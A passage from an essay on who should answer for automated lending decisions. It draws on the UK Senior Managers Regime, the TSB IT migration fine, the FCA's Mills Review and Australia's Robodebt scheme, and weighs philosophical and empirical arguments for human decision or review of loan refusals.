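The more important argument for the loan applicant is about reasons. The lender can send her a letter listing the factors behind her refusal. If she asks whether anyone considered how a factory closure would affect the scoring program, a second letter will contain whatever its drafters could agree on. Software can also answer questions, but it can't vouch for its answers. A manager questioned by a regulator or a judge has to answer the question she is asked, and she may contradict herself or have to admit that she never thought about it.

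This supports questioning people, which is much less severe than punishing them. A manager might give an excellent account of a decision that turned out badly.

### The Senior Managers Regime

The British rules grew out of the 2008 banking crisis and the scandal over LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that traders at several banks had manipulated. Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards, which complained in its 2013 report, *Changing Banking for Good*, that top bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It proposed assigning each important responsibility in a bank to a particular person. Parliament legislated the same year, and the Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016. By the end of 2019 it covered insurers and most other financial firms.

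The FCA enforces it together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It works in four steps:

1. The firm allocates each key area of its business to a senior manager, whom the regulator must approve.
2. A document called a Statement of Responsibilities records what she is accountable for.
3. She must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in her area.
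4. If a breach occurs, the regulator can act against her, but only if she failed to take steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken.

Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that rule before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they didn't. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, says the regulator can also act against a manager who broke the regulators' conduct rules, for example by failing to keep her part of the business under effective control. A bad outcome alone is not enough in either case.

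The regulators have declined to create a separate post for AI, so a firm has to assign responsibility for its software to existing posts. If the applicant's lender were British, its head of consumer lending might answer for the refusals, its chief operating officer for the scoring program and its chief risk officer for the checks on it. Each might say that the rule about furniture credit was another's responsibility. Their statements of responsibilities should settle who answers for the rule, if they were written with such a program in mind.

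The applicant could look up these managers on the FCA's public register. But they answer to the regulator, and the regime gives her no right to question them.

### The TSB migration

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) gives the fullest account of how regulators judge whether a manager took "reasonable steps" over technology. It sets out what Carlos Abarca did about the risks when he was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB had been renting its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over in 2015, TSB decided to move to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would build and run it with help from outside suppliers. Abarca had run the Spanish part of SABIS before he joined TSB.

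TSB planned to switch over in November 2017, but the work ran late, and Abarca was instrumental in the decision to postpone. The new schedule also slipped, and TSB departed from its testing plans to keep to it. Some services that went live early had problems. Eight weeks before the switch, TSB had still not ensured that SABIS had a complete system for managing its own suppliers, according to a passage of the notice quoted by The Stack.

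On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. The letter relied on assurances from the outside suppliers, several of which contained caveats. Abarca told his colleagues in a single paragraph that they could rely on the letter. He did not attach it, and the board never received it.

TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had trouble. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

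The PRA faulted Abarca for relying too heavily on the letter, which consisted partly of good intentions and expectations about unfinished work. He had not verified whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances, and had not made TSB formally reassess SABIS after the early problems. The PRA did not fault him for missing the errors in configuration, capacity and coding that caused most of the trouble. It set his fine at £116,600 and took off 30 per cent because he settled, leaving £81,620.

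The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. Abarca's fine was about one six-hundredth of that, so it added little to the total, and none of it went to customers. It did lead to a public explanation of who had relied on what, but only five years after the failure, and a customer locked out of her account in April 2018 needed somebody to answer that week.

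### Answering for a model that nobody can fully explain

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry argue it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, while the FCA thinks it is reasonable to expect them to have some understanding.

The TSB case suggests a way to set that degree. The PRA expected Abarca to ask what the supplier's confidence was based on, but nobody expected him to read the platform's code. Suppose the head of consumer lending buys a scoring program and receives a letter saying it is accurate and fair. If she files the letter and switches the program on, she repeats Abarca's mistake. She could instead run the program on last year's applications, then add a sofa bought on credit to some of them and see which decisions change. She could also have someone compare its refusals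 with those of loan officers every month, and keep the old scoring method ready in case the program starts to behave oddly.

She can do all of this without knowing how the program works inside. That might not be enough if the law also requires her to give applicants the true reasons for a refusal. If testing can't reveal those reasons, the reasonable step is to use a simpler program. The PRA was judging a computer migration, and it might expect more or less of someone who runs a program that keeps changing.

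### The Mills Review

In July 2026 the FCA published *The Mills Review*, a report on AI in consumer finance by one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, who drew on 140 written submissions. The review (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have alongside an AI system. An operator uses it as a tool, and a collaborator works with it. In the "consultant" role, the system recommends and the person decides. An approver authorises actions the system has prepared. An observer watches the results while the system acts within preset limits.

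Mills concludes that the Senior Managers Regime works well in the first three roles. When people only approve, overseeing the system becomes harder. When they only observe, managers will probably struggle to show "meaningful human control", which Mills defines as real understanding, authority and ability to intervene. Mills writes that at this stage "Accountability remains clear but harder to exercise." This means the regulator will still know who is named on the statement, but that person may not have been able to do much about what went wrong.

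Mills cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's work on responsibility gaps, and the submissions suggest a practical cause. Many firms expect to remain responsible for outcomes, yet report that they can see little of how their suppliers' models work and have little control over them. They wanted to know what counts as reasonable steps, and none asked for a different system of accountability. Mills thinks better testing tools and more transparent models might ease the difficulty.

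Mills also gives a reason to keep the regime. If firms race to adopt AI, some may come to treat regulators' fines as a business cost. A manager who is personally accountable has more reason to object, because she could lose her career, which her firm can't budget for.

For the review, the polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people online in April 2026. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents were highly concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong with AI in financial services, and 68 per cent about misuse of their data. Yet 20 per cent said they were likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they set. Only 26 per cent agreed that tools such as ChatGPT give reliable financial information or advice, while 36 per cent disagreed. Most of these questions concerned AI that helps people with their own money, so the answers are weaker evidence of how people feel about AI that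 a lender uses to judge them.

The review makes seven recommendations to the FCA's board:

- Review, within three to six months, how general-purpose AI tools outside the FCA's remit affect consumers.
- Coordinate more closely with other regulators at home and abroad.
- Monitor the move to more autonomous AI, and clarify what the existing rules require of firms and senior managers.
- Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess models itself.
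- Develop a framework for identifying and authorising AI agents and holding them to account.
- Use AI in the FCA's own supervision.
- Develop a public-interest AI service to help people with their finances.

The third recommendation matters most here, and it leaves the hard part to the FCA. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee had already asked in January for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need before they use AI.

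The FCA then published examples of good and poor practice in October, with a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers, as reported in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (O’Hanlon, 2026). In November it launched a platform that collects examples of how firms use AI (FCA, 2026). Within days it also published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in finance. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Rundle (2026) complained that the October examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Managers already had some warning about overreliance on a provider, because that was also Abarca's failing.

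### Whether the regime has changed conduct

The evidence that personal accountability improves behaviour is thin. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, nearly all the firms it surveyed thought the regime was having a good effect on individuals' behaviour. But the PRA was asking firms it supervises about a system it runs, and managers may sincerely believe they have become more careful even if they are not making fewer mistakes. All banks came under the regime on the same day, so there is no similar group of British banks to compare them with.

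Regulators have also seldom used it against individuals. O'Connor calls the action against Abarca "relatively rare". In the best-known earlier case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank. They punished him for something he did himself, which is much easier to prove than a failure to supervise. There might be few cases because managers now behave well, or because regulators find it hard to prove misconduct.

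The regime could also lead managers to protect themselves instead of their customers. A head of lending who fears an investigation may commission many reports on a program without changing the program. The TSB notice offers some protection against this, since the PRA was unimpressed by a reassuring document that nobody had checked.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear case of officials answering years too late for an automated financial decision, although it involved no bank or advanced AI. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used software to look for welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Entitlement depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread the total evenly across the period, a method known as income averaging.

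Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the other half. The software averages his A$26,000 over the whole year and counts A$1,000 as income in every fortnight, including those when he claimed benefits. He then receives a bill to repay benefits he was entitled to. To contest it, he has to find payslips that may be several years old.

Lawyers at another government department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government persisted with it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary held by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. *Accountability and justice* reports that the scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.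 About 381,000 of them faced demands for almost A$752 million, often from private debt collectors. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero.

The Robodebt inquiry did not report until July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, held 46 days of hearings, heard 115 witnesses and called the scheme "crude and cruel", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, and a sealed chapter refers individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. In a passage quoted by SBS, Holmes found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme once the criticism began, but instead chose "to double down" and attacked people who complained.

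The scheme also saved little money. It was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies alone at A$971 million.

The sum is simple enough to do by hand, so nobody can blame this on an inscrutable machine. Putting somebody's name on the scheme would not have been enough either, because Australia already had ministers who answered to Parliament for the department. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses them of ignoring warnings for almost five years. That accusation comes from their political opponents, but Holmes also found that the government fought its critics when it should have answered them. The scheme lacked someone who could make those in charge answer in 2017, as Holmes could in 2023. By then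 some officials had left. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but it had no power to penalise those who had gone.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall quickly on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system has an accident, the person nearest to it often takes the blame for something they barely controlled. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

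Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and made things worse, and early accounts blamed them more than they blamed the panel's designers.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving car that Uber was testing, is a harder case. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers. Uber had earlier cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Vasquez was at fault, but so were the people at Uber who had given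 one person the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself.

The clerk at the lender could easily be treated this way. If each refusal carried the words "reviewed by" and his name, the applicant would probably blame him, although he had only a few seconds and a number to go on. Daniel could be blamed too, since he signs the letters. The danger grows as AI takes on more of the work, because the lender could leave its staff to approve decisions they have no time to examine and then cite their approval when something goes wrong.

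Elish's objection does not count against holding senior managers answerable if they have real control. Abarca had that control. He was the listed owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt customers, he had already helped to postpone it once, and he decided how much his colleagues heard about the letter. The UK regime has the merit of assigning responsibility before anyone knows what will go wrong, which makes it harder to shift the blame to a junior employee afterwards. But a senior manager can be a crumple zone too. If the board insisted on the scoring program and refused to pay for tests, punishing the head of consumer lending would mainly protect the board.

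### Matching answerability to authority

A person who is answerable for a decision has to be able to give reasons for it and revise it. To do that, she needs information about how the decision was made and the authority to change it. Authority is of little use without the staff, time or money to find and correct errors. So it is fair to make a person answer for a decision only to the extent that she has the authority, information and resources to do so.

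But someone who could have obtained the information and didn't bother should count as having it. Otherwise managers would have an incentive to know as little as possible. For example, a manager who never tested the bureau's records cannot use her lack of test results as an excuse.

| Person | Authority | Information | Resources | Can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | None over the score or cut-off | The score | A few seconds per file | Passing on scores, and reporting anything odd that he notices |
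| Daniel | None over lending | The receipt | Time to write every Friday | Getting the receipt to someone who can act on it |
| Unseen reviewer | Can reverse a refusal | The file, without the receipt | Time to reopen a file | Checking the file, and asking whether the applicant has sent anything |
| Head of consumer lending | Can change the cut-off or withdraw the program | Whatever tests she orders | A budget and staff | The lending policy, and how the lender has set up the other three jobs |

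The lender can correct a mismatch either by letting Daniel reopen applications or by no longer presenting him as the person who deals with the applicant's complaint. If he could reopen applications, she could fairly hold him responsible for the result. Changing how the lender presents him is cheaper and at least honest, but it gets her no closer to a loan.

The same test applies to the firms that told Mills they had responsibility without control. The head of consumer lending can't see inside her supplier's model, so it would be unfair to expect her to explain every output. But she can still test it, limit the loans it decides, or refuse to buy it. If every supplier is equally secretive and every competitor uses one of them, she has less control, and regulators should expect less of her and more of the suppliers.

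If the board turns down her request for testing money, she should tell it in writing what she can no longer vouch for. If she had the power to stop the program and went ahead anyway, she must still answer for that, but the directors must also explain why they wanted an untested program.

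## The moral case for a human decision or a human review

The head of consumer lending can answer for the scoring program without having seen the applicant's file. Many people think that the applicant should also have a person consider her case, either by making the decision or only by reviewing it afterwards. Six arguments support one or the other, and people who ask for a human often don't distinguish between them.

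Two invented cases help to separate the arguments for human decisions. In the first, a lender replaces its loan officers with a model that makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 applications, where the officers made 80, and spreads them more evenly across ethnic groups. In the second, two sisters with identical finances apply to different lenders for the same loan. A loan officer refuses one and software refuses the other, and both refusal letters give the same true reason, that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. If an argument for human decisions no longer holds when the model makes fewer and fairer mistakes, it was an argument for good decisions, whoever makes them. An argument against only the software's refusal in the second case has to rest on the idea that human judgement is valuable in itself.

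### Accuracy

The most familiar argument is that a person catches what the model misses:

1. A lender ought to avoid wrong decisions when it can do so at reasonable cost.
2. A person who makes or checks the decisions will prevent more mistakes than she adds.
3. Therefore the lender ought to have a person make or check them.

With the better model, the second premise is false of human deciders, because the officers made more mistakes than the model. A reviewer could still help, but this is difficult because she may also overturn correct refusals. Suppose the model refuses 300 of the 1,000 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and wrongly approves another 30. A reviewer rereads all the refusals and approves 15 of the 20 applicants who were wrongly refused. If she also approves one in ten of the 280 who were rightly refused, she adds 28 mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to 63. If she approves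 only one in twenty, the total falls to 49.

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are generally unable to do the checking that such policies expect of them. Solove and Matsumi (2024) oppose letting machines make decisions about people, but accept that humans often review algorithmic output badly.

The reviewer is more likely to decide correctly if she has information the model lacked, such as the receipt for the furniture debt. Accuracy is therefore a reason to review refusals when the applicant has new information, but a poor reason to reread every file. Neither sister can complain on grounds of accuracy, since both refusals were correct.

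### Individual justice

Some people would object to the better model even if it never made a mistake, because it judges each applicant by what other people did:

1. Justice requires a lender to judge each applicant on the merits of her own case, without generalising from other people's.
2. A model can only generalise from other people's cases.
3. A person can judge a case on its own merits.
4. Therefore justice requires human judgement.

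Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a related complaint about courts, arguing that predictive algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, whereas the law is committed to looking closely at the individual.

The first premise is too strong for lending. A lender wants to know who will repay, and nobody can predict that without relying on how earlier borrowers behaved. The officer refused one of the sisters because people with heavy debts often default. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, adds that a model can take in a great deal of personal information, while a human may rely on crude averages.

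A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. Huq, a law professor, distinguishes predicting what someone will do from establishing what she has done, and borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. In the example, my laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. While I am out, I believe it is showing one now because it usually does. My friend walks past it and believes the same because the screen looks blue to her. If we are both wrong, I was unlucky, but her mistake suggests a problem with her eyesight.

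Suppose a bank freezes a customer's account because 95 per cent of accounts with the same pattern of transfers belong to fraudsters. The bank is in effect accusing her of fraud, but the statistic would be the same if she were innocent. Huq thinks the difference between statistical evidence and evidence about the individual matters mainly for deterring wrongdoing, which is the state's interest and not the accused person's. But a customer whose bank wrongly treats her as a criminal has her own interest in the bank looking at what she actually did. Software might be able to do that, so this is a demand for evidence about her more than for a human reviewer.

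*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a rule by how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. These criteria offer a way to decide who needs a closer look. A model that is excellent on average might still be unreliable for a woman who moved from Kenya last year and has an almost empty credit file. A lender could let the model decide ordinary cases and send hers to an officer, who could ask for her Kenyan bank statements.

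### Explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), starts from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests to those who make decisions about one. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to plan for an institution's decisions and to challenge them afterwards.
2. They can do neither without knowing the institution's rules, why it has them and how it applied them.
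3. Institutions can usually explain these things at a reasonable cost.
4. Therefore institutions usually owe an explanation to the people they make decisions about.

This is a good argument for a right to an explanation, but it doesn't establish a right to a human decision or review. Both sisters learned that they should pay off some debt before applying again, and the officer's letter was no more useful than the software's. To establish a right to a human, we would have to add that only people can explain decisions. But software can list the factors behind a score accurately, and loan officers sometimes don't know why they turned somebody down.

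The argument does count against a better model that nobody can explain. A lender choosing between that model and its old officers would have to weigh the officers' 30 extra mistakes per 1,000 applications against the explanations it could no longer give if it used the model. The third premise allows for this, since extra mistakes are a disadvantage.

The second premise also covers the reason for the rule. Whoever at the lender chose the debt limit should be able to defend it, but she can publish one defence for all applicants without reading either sister's file.

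### Contestation

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" took the trouble to look. Her case suggests this argument:

1. Anyone on the wrong end of a serious decision should have a real chance to show that it is mistaken.
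2. The chance is real only if whoever hears her can consider evidence and arguments that nobody planned for, and can change the decision.
3. Only a human can do this.
4. Therefore anyone on the wrong end of a serious decision should be able to get a human review.

The law professor Danielle Citron developed much of the case for the first two premises in *Technological Due Process* (2008), which is about government agencies. Programmers had written more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. An ordinary appeal would not necessarily have exposed them, because a hearing officer might trust the computer. Citron therefore proposed requiring hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on an automated decision. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to contest that covers private companies too. They point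 out that American law already lets people dispute some private decisions, such as a credit card charge.

The third premise is the weak one. The assistant described earlier, a language model with permission to change decisions, read the applicant's receipt and approved her loan. If the dispute is about whether she paid a debt, a good program may be all she needs. It is less suitable when she objects to the rule itself. An applicant who thinks it absurd to penalise people for buying furniture on credit needs someone who can press that objection with whoever controls the rule, even if the lender would rather keep the rule. The assistant follows the lender's instructions, but so do many employees, so the reviewer needs to be human and to have some independence.

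The argument holds even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the officers. If it wrongly refuses 20 people, it is no comfort to them that the officers would have wrongly refused more. The example of the two letters also suggests that people should be able to contest officers' decisions as well as automated ones, because the sister whose application went to an officer has as much reason to want a review as her sister, whose application went to the model.

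### Discretion and mercy

Rules sometimes have harsh results even when the facts are correct. Suppose a mortgage lender charges a $90 fee for late payment, and a man pays four days late because his wife has just died. There are two reasons why an employee might waive the fee. She might think that the rule exists to discourage carelessness and that he wasn't careless, which is discretion. Or she might think that the rule applies to him perfectly well but that she should spare him anyway, which is mercy. The argument for keeping a human who can do either has four steps:

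1. Any workable rule will sometimes treat a person more harshly than it should.
2. Whoever applies the rule should then be able to depart from it.
3. Departing from a rule well requires moral judgement that software lacks.
4. Therefore a human with power to depart from the rules should be available.

Huq objects that a hope for mercy cannot support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. Huq is right that nobody is entitled to receive it, but people may still be entitled to ask for it and have someone consider the request. The widower has no right to get his $90 back, but he might fairly resent a lender that had made it impossible for anyone to refund it.

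The better model only predicts more accurately who will repay, which has little to do with whether to waive the fee. The argument therefore still holds in the first case, although the third premise is now less secure. A current language model would probably recommend waiving the fee, and a lender could tell it to waive every fee in the month after a death. But that would be another rule, and some other customer will fall just outside it.

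The two letters differ if the loan officer was free to make an exception and thought about making one. One sister then had a chance that the other did not, even though nothing came of it. If the officer's manager had forbidden exceptions, the letters would not differ. In either case, the argument supports having someone with discretion whom a customer can ask, but it does not require that person to decide every application.

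### Recognition

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends a right to a human decision that would stand even if AI always reached the same conclusions as human experts. Her examples are a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. She borrows the idea of recognition respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who uses it for the respect that people are entitled to simply as moral agents. Her main argument can be set out like this:

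1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect.
2. When someone makes a grave decision about a person to whom she has special duties, as a judge has to a defendant, this respect requires her to endorse the decision as her own, aware of what it will do to that person's life.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. Therefore people have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases.

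The second premise requires somebody to do what Susienka calls "bearing the moral weight" of a decision. This differs from being available to take the blame if the decision is wrong, because somebody has to bear the weight of correct decisions too. She doubts that a reviewer is enough, because people given the power to override a system will be reluctant to use it, and because the review adds distance between whoever decides and the person affected.

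Her second argument is about the people who stop deciding. Following John Dewey, she holds that people flourish partly by taking responsibility for their society, and that they lose the ability to do so if they hand its hardest decisions to machines. This is a reason for a bank to keep some staff who can judge a hardship case. It gives a particular customer little ground for complaint if a machine decides their case, since the bank could train those staff on someone else's file.

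Of the six arguments, only recognition could make the software's letter objectionable in itself. But the officer's letter is better only if the officer thought about what the refusal would mean. An officer who spent forty seconds on the file and used a template gave one sister no more recognition than the software gave the other. The sisters can't tell the difference from the letters, but that alone doesn't make it worthless. Most of us would mind learning that a friend's kindness had been an act, even if we would never have noticed otherwise.

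A loan refusal is also much less serious than a life sentence. Susienka expects the protected decisions to concern liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the exact list to public debate. A lender has weaker duties to a stranger who applies for a car loan than a doctor has to a patient. Her argument is stronger when a bank decides whether to repossess the home of a family that has banked with it for twenty years. In that case, it supports having a person make the decision, with enough time to take it seriously.

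She allows exceptions. Someone who has suffered biased treatment from officials may prefer an AI judge, and she would not stop him from having one. This matters for credit, where many people have good reason to distrust a loan officer.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq considers decisions by the state, such as those about welfare benefits and bail, and finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. (Susienka mistakenly lists him among its advocates.) Huq argues that a right to some human involvement would add nothing, because people already choose a model's design, training data and goals. The right would have to give people a human judgement after the machine has classified them.

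In his view, opacity does not justify such a right, because human minds are black boxes too. We deal with one another without knowing how anyone's brain produces a decision. Judges may give no reasons for refusing to hear an appeal, and legislators pass laws whose wording they understand differently. With a model, an investigator can at least change one fact and run it again. A defendant confused by a criminal court might not find an algorithm any more confusing.

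People are also biased and inconsistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from sentencing guidelines that had worked like a simple algorithm. The gap between harsh and lenient judges then almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew. Huq cites another study which estimated that following a model could cut the share of released domestic-violence defendants who reoffended from 20 per cent to 10. He also doesn't accept that a human decision is always more dignified. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through her failings, and may prefer a machine that doesn't judge her.

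His most original argument is about the harm that appeals can do to others. He imagines that the state lets everyone like Catherine Taylor appeal to a human. The people he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, whom the machine correctly refused, will appeal too. The reviewer can't easily tell the honest from the dishonest, and money and education may be better predictors than merit of who appeals. Each time an Elizabeth wins, she gets a benefit that could have gone to someone in need. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives a similar example, in which wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and flawed human reviewers raise the grades.

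Human review may also be pointless or counterproductive. If the law makes a benefit depend on a fixed list of facts, a claimant gains nothing by telling a reviewer about other facts. Huq thinks that if the model leaves out something relevant, the state should add it for everyone, and that correcting individual cases may delay that change.

He instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the model must avoid flawed data and meet the usual standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. Audits and tests of the whole system, rather than reviews of single cases, would enforce this right. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes him as saying we should aim for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans."

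Huq would not let machines make decisions that need ethical judgement, or decisions for which there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict.

### Replies to Huq

A well-calibrated model can still be wrong about an individual applicant. In the usual statistical sense, a model is well calibrated if, for example, 30 of every 100 people to whom it assigns a 30 per cent risk of default go on to default. If the lender refuses all 100, it turns away 70 people who would have repaid, even though the model's risk estimate was accurate. Huq's standard requires more than calibration, but it still judges the system rather than the individual decision. He says the important question for Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. He compares this with criminal trials, where the standard of proof allows for some wrongful convictions.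 But tolerating unknown errors is different from refusing to correct one that somebody has pointed out, and courts that accept some risk of convicting the innocent do not usually refuse to consider new evidence that a particular prisoner is innocent.

The right would also be difficult to use. The applicant would need thousands of other people's records, which only the lender has, to show that the model is badly calibrated, but she needs just one receipt to show that she paid for her furniture. A regulator is much better placed to enforce Huq's right, and it could do so while she kept her own. The two rights also support each other. Huq grants that individual reviews might help to detect systemic problems, and a dozen complaints about furniture credit in April would have alerted the lender to a problem that its annual audit might have missed.

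The Elizabeths are a real difficulty, but how serious it is depends on what the reviewer has to judge. A reviewer can check a receipt with the shop in five minutes. If an applicant says he has become more responsible since his last default, she can only decide whether she believes him. A lender could therefore guarantee a review to anyone who offers evidence it can check, and be more cautious with other applicants. A private lender also bears much of the cost of a mistaken approval itself, whereas a welfare agency may have to take the money from another claimant.

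Solove and Matsumi argue against the general view that machines should replace flawed humans. They say decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also argue that automation favours whatever it can count, which changes the decision itself. A lender that once considered whether someone was trustworthy may end up considering only how many payments she has missed. This objection is strongest against scoring programs. Language models can read a letter about a divorce or a stay in hospital, so lenders no longer have to leave out such facts because they aren't numbers, though they may still do so because numbers cost less to process.

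Huq and Susienka differ most on recognition. Huq suspects that the wish for a human who adds nothing to accuracy or explanation is "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that our children may not share it. Susienka thinks that a person who loses their freedom without anyone taking the decision to heart has been wronged, whether or not they mind. Huq would be right about most refused loans, where the applicant wants the money and has no relationship with the officer. But I doubt that many people would call their wish for a human judge at a murder trial aesthetic.

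### Whether people prefer a human judge

Part of the case for a human rests on the claim that people mind a refusal more when it comes from a machine. *Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, tested this in ten studies published in 2022. In most of them, the researchers told participants that an algorithm or a human had accepted or rejected their application, for example for a loan or a membership, and then asked them to rate the company. This design is close to the case of the two sisters.

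*How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that accepted customers rated the company higher, and were more likely to recommend it, if a human rather than an algorithm had accepted them. Rejected customers rated it about the same either way. Most managers whom the researchers surveyed had expected customers to dislike rejection by an algorithm more than rejection by a person, and not to care who accepted them. The article, written for managers, gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so a bank can't judge from it whether having a human accept customers is worth an officer's salary.

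According to the researchers, people want credit for success and someone else to blame for failure. It is easier to feel special if a person chose you. Co-author Stefano Puntoni says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* that rejected customers "blame the decision-maker", whether that is a person or an algorithm. They accuse humans of bias and algorithms of ignoring what makes each customer unique.

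Choi and Chao, in *For Me or Against Me?*, later reported a partly different pattern. Their participants accepted unfavourable decisions more readily from AI than from a human because they presumed that AI was fair. Who made the decision mattered less when it was favourable. The two sets of results conflict on favourable decisions, but neither suggests that people mind a refusal more when it comes from software.

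People also choose algorithms quite often, especially when the algorithm has advantages such as greater accuracy. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports this finding from surveys in which about 4,000 people considered one of four situations: a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* explains that the survey randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm, described each one's cost, speed, accuracy and sources of information, and asked whether the person wanted to switch.

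People may dislike the way a decision is made rather than the use of a machine to make it. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that consumers expect algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, and object to this when the choice is a moral one. They also objected to human employees trained to decide the same way. Consumers might therefore object to a loan officer with a quota for closed hardship cases as much as to software.

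These experiments are weak evidence about rights. Rating a company is different from wanting an appeal, and someone can have a right that she doesn't care about. But the experiments do undermine the claim that a human refusal is kinder. In the studies by Yalcin and colleagues, telling customers that an employee was monitoring the algorithm did little to improve their reactions to good news, but calling the algorithm "Sam" did help. Customers who weren't told who had decided reacted as if a human had. Lenders therefore have an unfortunate incentive to not say who decided, or to give their software a name, because either can earn them some of the goodwill that comes from human attention.

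### Matching the human to the stakes

Having a person decide every application takes far more staff time than reviewing decisions only for those who ask. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. An officer who spends half an hour on each needs 500 hours. If a model decides instead and refuses 300 people, and 30 of them ask for a review that takes an hour, the reviews take 30 hours in total. The lender could use some of the time saved to do the reviews well.

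| Decision | Human involvement that seems justified | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a store card's limit by $200 | None in each case, if software can correct errors in the customer's data | Mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo |
| Refusing a car loan | A reviewer on request, with power to approve the loan and to report a bad rule | Contestation, and accuracy when there is new evidence |
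| Refusing someone the model has little information about | An officer who decides after asking for more | Individual justice |
| Freezing an account on suspicion of fraud | A reviewer within hours, who looks at what the customer did | Individual justice and contestation |
| Repossessing a home | A human decider who hears from the family first | Discretion and recognition |

The frozen account shows why a decision with serious consequences doesn't always need a human to make it. A customer who can't pay her rent may suffer more than one who can't buy a car, but if the bank waits for an employee to read her file before freezing the account, a thief could empty it. Software can reasonably freeze the account at two in the morning, but somebody should review her transfers by lunchtime and, if they were legitimate, let her pay the rent.

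## What the law requires by way of human review

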